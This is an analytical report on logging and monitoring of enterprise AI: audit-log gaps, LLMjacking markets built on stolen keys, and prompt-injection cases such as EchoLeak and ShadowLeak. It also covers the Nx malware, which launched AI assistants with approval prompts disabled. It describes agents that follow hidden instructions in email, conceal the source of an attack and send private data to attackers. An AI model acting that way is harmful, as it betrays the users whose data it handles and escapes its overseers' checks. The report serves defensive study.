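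Korman reported the problem to Microsoft on 4 July. Microsoft's responses are known mainly from his account. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case tracker still listed the company as trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would come out on 17 August. It declined to assign a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track known vulnerabilities. Its first reason was that customers didn't need to do anything to receive the fix. When Korman objected that this wasn't Microsoft's published policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the fault "important" and that only "critical" ones qualified. Korman accepts that this second reason matches the policy, but he disagrees with the policy. On 14 August, he writes, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers.

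Microsoft may have had much earlier warning. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, described the gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. The fix seems to work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test with a similar request after the fix, and this time the audit record listed the files.

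It isn't clear how much harm the gap did. Korman argues that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 may well have an incomplete audit log, because the fault was so easy to trigger. According to heise online, attackers probably knew about the fault from the 2024 talk. Neither gives a count of missing entries or a known case of theft. The text of the conversations was probably still in the users' mailboxes, so an investigator who already suspected a particular employee might have found out what happened. But an automatic rule that searched the audit log for access to sensitive files would have missed any access that wasn't logged. The lack of notice makes this worse, because a company checking its old logs may take a missing entry as evidence that nobody opened the file.

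A similar problem affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August and September 2025 the audit log did not record four types of change that Microsoft's documentation said it would. They included changes to an agent's sign-in requirements and to the setting that controls its conversation log. Somebody with editing rights could therefore have opened an internal agent to anonymous users and stopped recording its conversations, without an audit record of either change. Microsoft rated this "important" as well and fixed it by early October. Datadog Security Labs later found in tests that two of the four types of change were logged only some of the time or not at all. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce this.

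Pistachio and Datadog both sell security products, but Microsoft changed its software after both reports, which is good evidence that the faults were real. Both companies found the gaps while testing the logs closely. Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, and waited 24 hours to see which changes appeared in the logs. An ordinary customer has little reason to do this, so a gap in a supplier's log could go unnoticed for a long time.

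The supplier may even have a better record than its customer. For a few advanced Anthropic models that Google hosts, including Claude Mythos 5, Google Cloud can send a log of prompts and answers to Anthropic in real time so Anthropic can look for abuse. The customer has to consent but doesn't have to keep its own log, so Anthropic's safety team could have the full text while the customer's security team has none. Anthropic's monitoring may help catch serious misuse of the model, but Anthropic isn't well placed to know which of the customer's employees should be asking about payroll.

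### Personal and shared accounts

When staff use personal AI accounts, the employer has no log to switch on, because the provider's records belong to the employee's account. Rao and colleagues note that some staff do this for certain questions even though they have approved AI tools. Some companies monitor this traffic on devices they manage, but they don't automatically keep the text. Microsoft says its retention policies cover prompts to other companies' AI applications only if the customer has set up a policy to capture the content. Monitoring the approved assistant can also make this problem worse. If employees learn that their manager can read every prompt, some may take their more awkward questions to their own phones.

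Many applications reach a model through one account or key for all their users, so the company can't tell from its logs who or what was responsible for a request. For example, when an application uses a standard Google API key (a secret code that identifies a program to a service), Google Cloud attributes every request to a single service account. The log also includes the caller's internet address, but this is the same every time if all requests come from the same application server.

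Google recommends that each program use its own credentials. On Bedrock, developers can attach tags to each request, for example to name the team responsible. AWS fills in every other field of the prompt log automatically, but these tags appear only if the application supplies them. A developer in a hurry can leave them out and the application will still work. The omission becomes a problem only when someone needs to find out which of 300 users, or which of six agents, sent a request.

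An agent that acts under a person's own account is even harder to identify, as with the clerk whose assistant sent an email in her name. Some suppliers do distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. According to Pistachio, when Copilot opens a file for someone, Microsoft records a Copilot interaction rather than an ordinary file access by that user. But suppliers have no common standard for identifying agents, and Rao and colleagues describe the use of agent identifiers as immature.

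### Is storage or review the real expense?

The NIST participants said that comprehensive monitoring was expensive but gave no figures. A rough estimate suggests that keeping logs, as distinct from reading them, is cheap. If 10,000 staff each send 20 prompts a day, and each prompt and its answer take up 6 kB (about a thousand words), the logs grow by 1.2 GB a day. Keeping them for 180 days, Microsoft's default for Copilot audit records, takes 216 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

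The 6 kB assumption is the most likely to be wrong, because an application may add emails, documents and the earlier conversation to each prompt. If an average log entry is 100 kB, the total rises to 20 GB a day, or 3.6 TB over 180 days. If each of the 20 requests also starts an agent that calls the model 20 times, the total rises to 400 GB a day, or 72 TB over the same period. Storing that much is no longer trivial, especially if the company also pays to index the text and make it searchable.

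Google offers the option of logging only a fraction of requests to save storage. This is a poor choice for security. If the log keeps a random 10% of requests, an attack that takes a single request has a 90% chance of leaving no text in the log. Larger campaigns are easier to catch. If the same malicious email reaches 40 mailboxes and each assistant reads it once, there is about a 98.5% chance that the log contains at least one copy.

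Reading the logs takes too much labour to do by hand. If 10,000 staff produce 200,000 prompts a day, skimming each prompt for 30 seconds would take about 208 people working eight hours a day, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. If the software wrongly flags one prompt in a thousand, it produces 200 false alarms a day. Checking each for ten minutes takes about 33 hours, which is a day's work for more than four full-time analysts. If it wrongly flags one in ten thousand, the checks take a little over three hours. These error rates are only illustrative, but they show how strongly staffing costs depend on the detector's accuracy. The detector also costs money to run, particularly if it is another language model that has to process all the same text.

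For ordinary chat assistants, reviewing records probably costs more than storing them, and the cost of storage isn't a very convincing reason to keep none. A company that can't afford analysts could still keep six months of text and search it after an incident. Storage costs are a more serious objection for busy agents.

### The case against recording everything

Some organisations have good reasons not to keep prompt logs. People paste contracts, medical details, passwords and complaints about colleagues into AI systems, and a full log copies all of it. The clerk's assistant puts her overnight mail into its prompts, so the log would also contain messages from people who don't know the assistant exists. Removing names doesn't fully solve the privacy problem. Chan and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, point out that the times and details of an agent's activities can be enough for an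 outsider to identify its user.

The log is also worth stealing, because an intruder could find many of the most sensitive passages in one place instead of searching thousands of mailboxes and folders. Datadog's rule *Bedrock model invocation logging should be enabled* recommends turning on the prompt log but warns customers not to keep it in publicly accessible storage. Even an audit log without prompts can contain secrets. When a customer attaches descriptive data to a model call on the newer endpoint, AWS copies it word for word into the optional audit record, and tells customers not to put passwords or other sensitive values in that data.

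An organisation's lawyers may also want it to keep fewer records of AI use than its security team wants. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a concern from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot opened certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, even if Copilot looked at them only briefly. Redgrave advises IT, legal and information governance teams to work closely together.

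Customers also worry about the copies that suppliers keep. In *Enable Zero Data Retention*, Sindham (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum how to turn off all prompt logging and human review for Azure OpenAI, and a Microsoft moderator replied that this needs formal approval. This is a single request, and Sindham gave no reason for it. A customer can refuse to let its supplier keep prompts and still keep its own log, with its own rules about who may read it. A company that treats these as one decision may keep its prompts private from the supplier but have no log to use in an investigation.

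The privacy objection is strongest against keeping the full text of everyone's prompts for a long time where many people can read it. It is much weaker against a tool-call log that records an assistant sending an email with three attachments to an outside address. That record could still embarrass someone, but it reveals far less than the full conversation, and it would have been enough to alert the clerk's company.

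## How do criminals profit from stolen access to models that nobody watches?

Some attackers only want to use an organisation's AI, not take its files. Brucato (2024) gave this kind of theft its name in *LLMjacking*, a report for the cloud security company Sysdig. It works much like the older crime of mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. According to Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, people who found a leaked AWS key used to start by trying to send spam, mine cryptocurrency or gain more access to the account. During 2024, they began to try Bedrock, AWS's model service, just as early.

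### How the trade works

Anyone with a copy of a cloud key can use whatever services it unlocks. In the cases Permiso investigated for its clients, the thief had almost always found the key on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where somebody had published it by mistake. Thieves have also exploited other failures of access control, taking keys from a web server with a known flaw or from a storage folder that its owner had left open to the public.

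A thief with many keys can put them behind a reverse proxy, a server that forwards customers' requests to the model provider. Customers get access without seeing the keys, so they can't copy them, and the seller can track how much text each key processes and what it costs.

A request made with a stolen key looks valid, so the provider bills the account holder. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* confirms that the holder of a compromised account is responsible for the charges. It adds that intruders sometimes request a higher quota, the limit on how much an account can use a model in a given time.

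The theft can go on for a long time because the customer's own applications keep working, unless the intruder uses up the whole quota and the provider starts rejecting legitimate requests. The audit log records the intruder's calls to the models, but they look normal to someone who doesn't know which addresses and models to expect. The spending appears in the cost records, but if nobody has set an alert on them, the first person to notice may be whoever checks the monthly bill.

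Criminals can get access to models through a company's cloud account even if the company doesn't use AI. By September 2024, Sysdig had seen intruders turn on models that the account holder had never enabled. A company with no AI projects would have no reason to list its cloud account in an inventory of AI systems or to turn on prompt logging, and AWS notes that an intruder is unlikely to turn on logging either.

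### Sysdig's two reports

Brucato's May 2024 report describes a thief who broke into a server through an old flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and found cloud credentials. The thief's software could test keys for ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS. At this stage it only checked what each key could do, without running any real prompts.

The evidence that the thief meant to sell access was indirect. The testing software referred to a reverse proxy, and a program identifying itself as that proxy then tried to use models with the stolen credentials. Brucato reported no sale or buyer. Krebs on Security (2024), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, later went further and wrote that Sysdig had found the attackers selling access. Sysdig had configured the logs to collect as much data as possible, so the account was apparently a research set-up and not a customer's.

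Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* followed in September 2024 with much better evidence of what people did with the access. Sysdig had watched attackers' calls to Bedrock for several months and typically saw a few hundred requests a day. But on 11 July 2024 attackers made 61,000 requests in three hours, nearly six a second, and on 24 July they made another 15,000. Those two bursts account for about 90% of the 85,000 requests Sysdig recorded. Anyone looking at a graph of usage on 11 July would have seen the burst, but a few hundred requests a day could easily go unnoticed in an account that runs a busy application.

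About 95% of the prompts were for role-play, in which a user chats with the model as if it were a fictional character, and most of these chats were sexual. Many role-play programs require users to supply their own model access, and long conversations are expensive, so there is a market for cheap access. Sysdig also describes customers whom a provider has banned and customers in sanctioned countries. It traced one set of prompts to a student in Russia who was using a stolen AWS account for a university chatbot project.

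Some intruders checked whether an account was recording prompts, so the prompts researchers captured come mostly from people who didn't check or didn't care. More careful groups may have wanted the access for something else.

Sysdig also reports that requests rose tenfold in July. The two bursts alone could explain the increase, so the figure isn't good evidence of how fast the trade was growing.

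### Permiso's bait key

Permiso, which also sells cloud security, first saw this abuse at a client on 20 February 2024, and several more cases followed. None of the affected clients had turned on the prompt log, which AWS leaves off by default, so Permiso could see that somebody was running models but not what for. In June it set up a honeypot account with the prompt log on, and on 25 June it put a key to that account in a file on GitHub, as its clients had done by accident.

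Strangers began trying to use the key within minutes. According to Permiso's timeline, attackers from a dozen networks kept trying to use Bedrock through the account for almost six weeks before one of them began making thousands of calls on 5 August. Over two days, the prompt log recorded more than 75,000 successful calls, nearly all from a single address in Moldova. Krebs on Security gives a different timeline, writing that a sex-chat service was also using the key within minutes.

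Almost all of the conversations were sexual role-play, and a small share involved the sexual abuse of children. The audit log alone would have shown that a stranger was using the account, since it listed the calls with their times and the Moldovan address.

Ian Ahl, who leads Permiso's threat research, told Krebs on Security that the operators of such chat services charge subscribers but run the prompts on somebody else's account to avoid paying for them. Permiso suspected one site because almost every character name it looked up from the prompts also appeared there. The site denied involvement and said it ran its own models on its own infrastructure. Its subscriptions started at $5 a month. Permiso's two-day experiment cost $3,500, mostly for the 75,000 calls to the model. At that rate, a month of traffic would cost $52,500, so an operator who paid for the model would need about 10,500 subscribers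 at $5 a month to cover the bill.

AWS noticed the leaked key on the day Permiso published it and sent an email suggesting what to do. On 1 August it placed restrictions on the key, but at the time these didn't cover Bedrock. It blocked the abuse on 6 August, about 35 hours after the heavy use began and 42 days after the first misuse.

AWS told Krebs on Security that its services had worked as designed and that the researchers had chosen not to act on its warning. The objection is fair, because a customer who read the first email and withdrew the key would have stopped the abuse nearly six weeks before it became expensive. The 42 days therefore show how long misuse can last if nobody responds, but not how long it usually lasts. Still, AWS's automatic restrictions on leaked keys did not originally cover Bedrock. AWS had added it by the time Permiso's report came out.

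### What does a delay cost?

Permiso's $3,500 figure is an actual bill, while Brucato's figure of over $46,000 a day is a worst case he calculated from AWS's prices and limits.

Brucato assumed that a thief was running Anthropic's Claude 2 at the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute. AWS charged $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens. He used the average, $0.016, so the thief would run up charges of $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Doing the same in four AWS regions at once would cost $46,080 a day.

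The loss grows in proportion to the time it takes somebody to stop the abuse:

| Time until somebody stops the abuse | At Brucato's worst case | At the average rate of Permiso's bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1,920 | $73 |
| 1 day | $46,080 | $1,750 |
| 7 days | $322,560 | $12,250 |
| 30 days | $1,382,400 | $52,500 |

In the worst case, a company would lose about $1,900 if it notices within an hour, or about $1.4 million if it waits 30 days for the bill. Permiso's traffic was heavy enough for AWS to step in, but it cost about a twenty-sixth as much as Brucato's worst case.

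Real losses tend to be smaller because the worst case requires the thief to use the entire quota in four regions every minute of the day, and the thief may not have enough customers to do that. Demand also comes in bursts, as Sysdig's July figures show, and a seller with many keys may spread requests among them. Permiso paid an average of at most 4.7 cents per call. At that price, the few hundred requests Sysdig saw on a typical day would cost roughly $10 to $40.

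Brucato's average price is also probably too high for role-play. Chat programs usually send the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, so input far exceeds output. If 90% of the tokens were input, the average price would be $0.0096 per thousand and the worst-case cost would fall to about $27,600 a day.

The $46,080 figure covers one model at the prices and initial quota of early 2024, so an intruder who persuades AWS to raise the quota could spend more. In September, Sysdig raised its estimate to over $100,000 a day for thieves who used Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model, though it didn't show the calculation. Thirty days at that rate would cost over $3 million. Neither of Sysdig's 2024 reports includes a victim's bill.

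Whether anyone notices also depends on what the account normally costs. An extra $1,750 a day would be obvious to a small firm that usually pays $500 a month. It would add about 5% to the bill of a company that spends $1 million a month on cloud services, and somebody there might attribute the increase to a busy month.

### The case against Storm-2139

A lawsuit by Microsoft describes the people in this trade in more detail, though only from the plaintiff's side. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), Microsoft filed the case under seal in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court unsealed it in mid-January. On 27 February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, who it believes live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It calls their network Storm-2139.

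Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a division of labour. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them to customers, often with several levels of service and price, and users made the images. The tools included an easy-to-use program for requesting images and a reverse proxy that passed the requests to Microsoft's service with stolen keys, so customers needed neither technical skill nor an account.

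Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to generate thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. No court seems to have published a judgment testing these allegations.

Microsoft says it discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to make prohibited content, and then learned that the keys were stolen. Its account doesn't mention any customer noticing first. Microsoft was in a better position to notice because it stores prompts and generated content for up to 30 days to look for abuse, unless it has approved a customer's request to turn this off. The customers may have had no such record.

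The supplier's monitoring can miss stolen access, though. Three of the alleged users got into Microsoft's systems but apparently made nothing that broke its rules, so a filter for forbidden content would be unlikely to flag them. The customer whose access was stolen could still notice unexplained usage, or requests for images if the company never makes any.

Microsoft said in its public announcement that members of the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but in its complaint, filed the same day, it said that precisely how they got the keys was unknown. The complaint mentions both keys that developers leave in published code and data breaches. If some of the keys came from breaches, searching public code for leaked keys wouldn't have protected every victim.

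The size of the business is also unclear. Microsoft puts its own loss above $5,000, a threshold in the US computer crime law it is suing under, and gives no figure for what its customers lost. One email to its lawyers claimed that a single proxy had over 3,500 users, but the number isn't reliable, because Microsoft says several of these emails came from suspected members trying to blame others. The court's early orders let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, and in February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators.

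### Thirteen model calls in a larger break-in

Some thieves who run models on a stolen account are mainly interested in other things. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an AWS account on 28 November 2025. The intruder found a working key in publicly readable storage, next to documents for an AI system, and had administrator rights within about ten minutes. Over the next hour and 40 minutes, the intruder copied passwords and other secrets, program code, logs and internal files. The intruder used 19 identities during the attack, which made the activity harder to follow.

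Model abuse was a small part of this attack. Between the 58th minute and the end, the intruder called models 13 times, trying at least nine different ones. Brucato and Clark don't give the cost of these calls, but it was probably trivial. The intruder also rented a powerful machine of the kind used to train AI models, at $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes, at a cost of less than $3. Running it for a month would have cost about $23,600.

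A cost alert would not have helped here, because the intruder spent little and left within two hours. Brucato and Clark used the audit log to reconstruct the attack minute by minute. It recorded a new administrator account 11 minutes into the attack, and later 13 calls to models, including some that nobody in the company may ever have used. A security team watching only for strange model calls would have learned of the break-in three quarters of an hour later than one that also watched for new administrator accounts.

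The prompt log was off, so the purpose of the 13 calls is unknown. The intruder may have been testing the account before selling access to it. The intruder left behind an unfinished tool for producing new Bedrock credentials, which suggests plans for longer use, but lost access before using it.

Brucato and Clark also believe that the intruder used a language model to write code and make decisions during the attack. They cite the attack's speed, a reference to a code repository that doesn't exist, and attempts to enter accounts with made-up account numbers. These are good clues but not proof, since people also copy bad code and guess account numbers.

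### Model servers left open to the internet

A thief can use a model server without a stolen key if the server accepts requests from anyone. Many people and organisations run models on their own machines with free software such as Ollama. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, as TechInformed explains, but an operator can change a setting so that it accepts requests from other machines. If nothing else limits access, it may then be open to the whole internet.

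When strangers use an open server, its owner loses computing time and pays for the electricity but doesn't get a bill for each token. This costs the owner less than LLMjacking through a cloud account, though the owner also has no bill that might reveal the abuse. An open server that passes requests on to a commercial model is a bigger problem because the owner also pays for every request.

In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, recorded about 175,000 such servers running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 23,000 generated most of the activity. Nearly half of the machines had tool calling set up, so a stranger might be able to use them to run code or operate other software as well as chat.

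The count of 175,000 machines covers nearly ten months, and many of them may have been reachable only briefly. SentinelLABS made 7.23 million observations, or about 25,000 a day. If the scans recorded each machine no more than once a day, at most about 25,000 were visible on an average day, which is close to the size of the persistent core. The scans also can't show whether strangers used a machine or whether its owner would have noticed, and some machines may have belonged to hobbyists and held nothing valuable.

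Honeypots record who looks for exposed models. GreyNoise, a company that tracks scanning and attacks on the internet, ran decoy Ollama servers and recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of them in the 11 days from 28 December. Whoever was using them tried the names of more than 73 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked harmless questions such as how many states the US has. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for misconfigured proxies that would give free access to paid models.

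That is a reasonable explanation, since an ordinary Ollama server wouldn't have most of those models. But the decoys recorded only the search. GreyNoise inferred that somebody was building a list of targets, but didn't see anyone use or sell one. It also thinks a separate campaign in its data, which tested servers for a software flaw, was probably run by security researchers. Counts of honeypot sessions can therefore include activity that isn't criminal.

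In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) claim to have found a market for stolen access to models. Their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 sessions on its own honeypots between December 2025 and January 2026. They describe a chain in which automated scanners find open servers, other machines test them, usually two to eight hours later, and a website sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price. The site advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

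At those discounts, a seller would earn between $1,400 and $2,100 from $3,500 worth of model use, the size of Permiso's bill. That is less than the victim loses, but the seller has almost no costs if the access is stolen.

Cohen and Fogel link the testing to the website by its timing and by shared internet infrastructure. The honeypots could record the tests but not the sales, so it is unclear how much of the site's supply came from open servers and how much from stolen keys or other sources. The 35,000 sessions also include activity unrelated to this trade. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from what Pillar considers a separate group, looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. That group probably wanted access to companies' internal systems more than cheap access to models.

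The two companies may also have recorded some of the same activity, so adding their totals could count some of it twice. One of GreyNoise's two busiest addresses, with 30,514 sessions, falls within the block that Pillar attributes to the marketplace. That address could belong to the same operation or to another customer of the same hosting company.

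## How have attackers turned an organisation's own assistants and agents against it?

People who steal access to models mostly want free computing power. Other attackers want what an AI system can reach, such as mailboxes, customer records and code, and some have used AI services to disguise an ordinary break-in. Six well-documented cases came to light in 2025. Two of them, EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, were demonstrations by security researchers and had no known victims. Real attackers carried out the other four. One group stole the tokens of the sales chatbot Drift, another put malware into the programming tool Nx, somebody published an email add-on that secretly copied messages, and a spying operation passed its commands through OpenAI.

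### EchoLeak: stealing files with an email

Researchers have attacked real products in almost the same way as the stranger's email attacked the hypothetical accounts clerk's assistant. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way to take confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending its user an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a case study of the attack, based on Aim's publications.

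The email contained instructions written as ordinary business text, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed them. When the user later asked Copilot a question that led it to search recent mail, Copilot read the email along with everything else and followed the instructions. Its answer included a reference to an image whose address contained sensitive details from the user's material. The program that displayed the answer fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user doesn't have to click anything.

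A company's ordinary security tools would have had little evidence of the attack. Copilot read only files that its user could read, and it did so because the user had asked a question. The request for the image went through a Microsoft service on Copilot's list of permitted destinations, so a firewall would have recorded another connection to Microsoft. The user would have seen what looked like a broken image. The attacker also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer gave no hint of the attack's source. Reddy and Gujral class this last technique as a logging and monitoring problem.

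One paper's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which refers to the product it affected. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation against customers. Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. The flaw was therefore open for about four months after the report, plus however long it had existed before. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

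*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar flaw in Copilot, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. An email could make Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox and put it in a link, but the data left only if the user clicked the link. EchoLeak needed no click, so a suspicious user could no longer stop the attack by ignoring the link.

A customer's own records should have contained most of the evidence of an attack like this. The audit log's entry for the bad answer should have listed an outsider's email alongside confidential files, though probably without an injection warning, since the filter had missed the email. The stored text of the answer should have included the odd image address. But an investigator would have needed a reason to look up that text and match it to the audit log. The log also wasn't fully reliable until Microsoft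 fixed the missing-file fault in August 2025.

A company that read the announcement on 11 June and kept audit records for the default 180 days could have searched back to mid-December 2024. That covers the whole period between Aim's discovery and Microsoft's fix, but a company that waited until October would have lost most of the records from that period. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation, which is some reassurance, though outsiders can't check how thoroughly it looked.

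### ShadowLeak: a leak from the supplier's servers

Later in 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated an attack that leaves the customer with even less evidence. It targeted Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that searches the web and other sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail so that it can search their email as well.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how researchers sent an email with instructions the recipient couldn't see. When the recipient asked an agent to research the day's mail, it read that email and another containing an employee's name and address. The agent then sent the employee's details to the researchers by opening a web address that belonged to them. The recipient didn't approve this step and saw no sign of it.

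The agent rejected the researchers' early attempts as malicious, and later ones worked only some of the time. Radware says the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests, though it doesn't say how many it ran. It also believes the same approach would work through other connections, including shared drives, calendars and Microsoft Teams, but it demonstrated the attack only through Gmail.

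In EchoLeak, the leak started when a program on the user's side fetched an image. In ShadowLeak, the request went directly from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's, so it never passed through the company's network or the employee's computer. Radware concludes that a company's usual defences can't detect the leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says only that the leak could be missing from the records of the user's browser and the company's devices. Some evidence would remain, such as the malicious email in the mailbox, but a company would have to know which of thousands of emails to examine.

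The missing record is the agent's tool-call log, with the full web addresses it opened, which only OpenAI can keep. If an employee had connected a personal ChatGPT account to work mail, the employer could hardly ask for it. Even the full log would take some effort to interpret, because a research agent routinely opens unfamiliar websites. The suspicious part is the order of events, in which the agent reads private mail and then sends part of it to an address from a stranger's message.

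Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. There is no evidence of a public campaign against users. Radware, which was then inviting companies to test a product for protecting agents, recommends continuously comparing an agent's actions with what its user asked for. That may be good advice, but a customer can't simply install such a check inside OpenAI's cloud.

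### Salesloft Drift: when the thief has the chatbot's token

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites for visitors to contact them. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other software, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. The connection relies on an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service use another without a password. Anyone who steals the token can usually do whatever the chatbot could.

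The Hacker News (2025) reports that, according to Google's investigation firm Mandiant, the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They later got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that customers had given Drift. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used these tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data between about 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and other credentials. These could give access to further systems or supply the LLMjacking trade.

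Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google discovered that the group had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A customer that had checked only its Salesforce records would have missed this.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, but only 22 companies had confirmed an impact by the time the GitHub break-in became public in September. Neither number is a count of thefts, because the 700 includes organisations that may have lost nothing and the 22 includes only companies that checked and were willing to disclose an impact.

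The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was one of the victims. According to Cloudflare (2025), the intruder first signed in to the company's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August. Over the next two days, the intruder listed the types of record in the account, counted its users and contacts, and studied how support cases worked. After almost 48 hours of inactivity, the intruder returned on 16 August to count the cases. The next morning, the intruder stole the data from a new internet address in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft.

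Cloudflare learned of the breach from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, 11 days after the first sign-in and six days after the theft. The stolen support cases included whatever customers had pasted into them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any.

The intruder's activity looked legitimate because Drift was supposed to have access to Salesforce. The traffic also ran directly between the intruder's rented servers and Salesforce's, without crossing Cloudflare's own network. A prompt log would not have helped, because the intruder didn't need to ask the chatbot anything. The language model played no role in the theft, and the intruder could have done the same with a calendar program that had the same permissions. The Drift case counts as an attack on an AI system only because companies had given an AI product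 broad access and then did little to monitor how it used that access.

The useful record was Salesforce's log of what the Drift account did. One warning sign was a sign-in from an unfamiliar address. Another was that the account counted every user and exported every support case, which a website chatbot would seem to have no reason to do. The export came four and a half days after the first sign-in, so an alert on any earlier step could have prevented the main theft. Larsen and colleagues say that deleting the export jobs didn't affect the logs, and Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from what remained. Cloudflare's main problem was therefore that nobody acted on the record in time, rather than that it was missing. Cloudflare now advises companies to watch for large exports and unfamiliar sign-ins, but admits that traffic between two outside suppliers can be difficult to log.

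### Nx: malware that ran the victim's own AI tools

Nx is a set of free tools for building software, installed about six million times a week and distributed through npm, a public library of program packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to put malicious versions of Nx on npm. These versions were available for four hours according to the Nx team's own report (Strumpflohner, *S1ngularity*), or just over five according to Kurmi (2025, *s1ngularity*).

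Anyone who installed a malicious version also ran a program that searched the computer for passwords, tokens and other secrets. The program then checked for a command-line AI assistant, such as Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with settings that reduced or removed approval requests, and told it to look for more files worth stealing. Finally, the program uploaded everything it had found to a new public page on the victim's GitHub account.

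According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, over 1,700 users had secrets published in this way. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private code repositories public through at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. In a third wave that began on 31 August, they published over 500 repositories from one organisation.

AI contributed much less than the headlines might suggest. Wiz, which sells cloud security, studied data from over a thousand of the cases and found that the AI search got data out in under a quarter of them. About half of the victims had at least one of the AI assistants installed, and some of these assistants weren't set up properly. Claude refused the instructions in almost a quarter of its interactions, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could open stopped almost a quarter of its searches. In many other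 cases, the assistants searched only the Nx folder and found nothing sensitive.

The 20,000 files leaked this way contained fewer than 100 unique, valid secrets, compared with over 2,000 in the attack as a whole. If the two figures cover the same victims, the AI search supplied less than 5% of the secrets. Conventional code did most of the harm, and would have done so on a computer without AI. The case still shows how an attacker can use an assistant without stealing access to it. The assistant was already installed, used the programmer's account, and read files that the programmer could read.

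The Nx team quickly realised that something was wrong, partly because community members alerted it and partly because the malicious versions lacked the signature that shows where a package came from. Its users took much longer to find out. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations whose secrets had leaked, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it. The Nx team had posted warnings on the public pages that held the stolen data, but these pages often belonged to employees' own GitHub accounts, and the warnings didn't reach the employers' security teams.

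Slow discovery left almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens working more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken the public pages down. Almost 80% still worked by the evening of 29 August, and the share fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk. Most of the owners either didn't know that a stranger might have their token or hadn't yet replaced it.

A company could have noticed the misuse from a record on the programmer's computer showing which program started the AI assistant and with what settings. When a person opens an assistant to ask a question, it doesn't start in the middle of a package installation with its approval requests switched off. The assistant's prompt log would also have contained the attacker's instructions. For uploads to company accounts, GitHub's audit log would have shown new repositories with nearly identical names. Uploads to personal accounts left no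 trace in that log, so the record on the computer mattered more for those.

### postmark-mcp: the extra recipient

Many assistants connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The add-on that connects an assistant to a particular service is called an MCP server, although it may be only a small program on the user's own computer. In September 2025, somebody published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm. It let an assistant send email through Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses' applications. From version 1.0.16, it also sent a blind copy of every message to an outside address. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the add-on.

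The security company Koi discovered the change when its scanning software flagged the new version. Koi estimates that the developer would have received between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. This assumes that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, or about 300 organisations, and that each sent between 10 and 50 emails a day.

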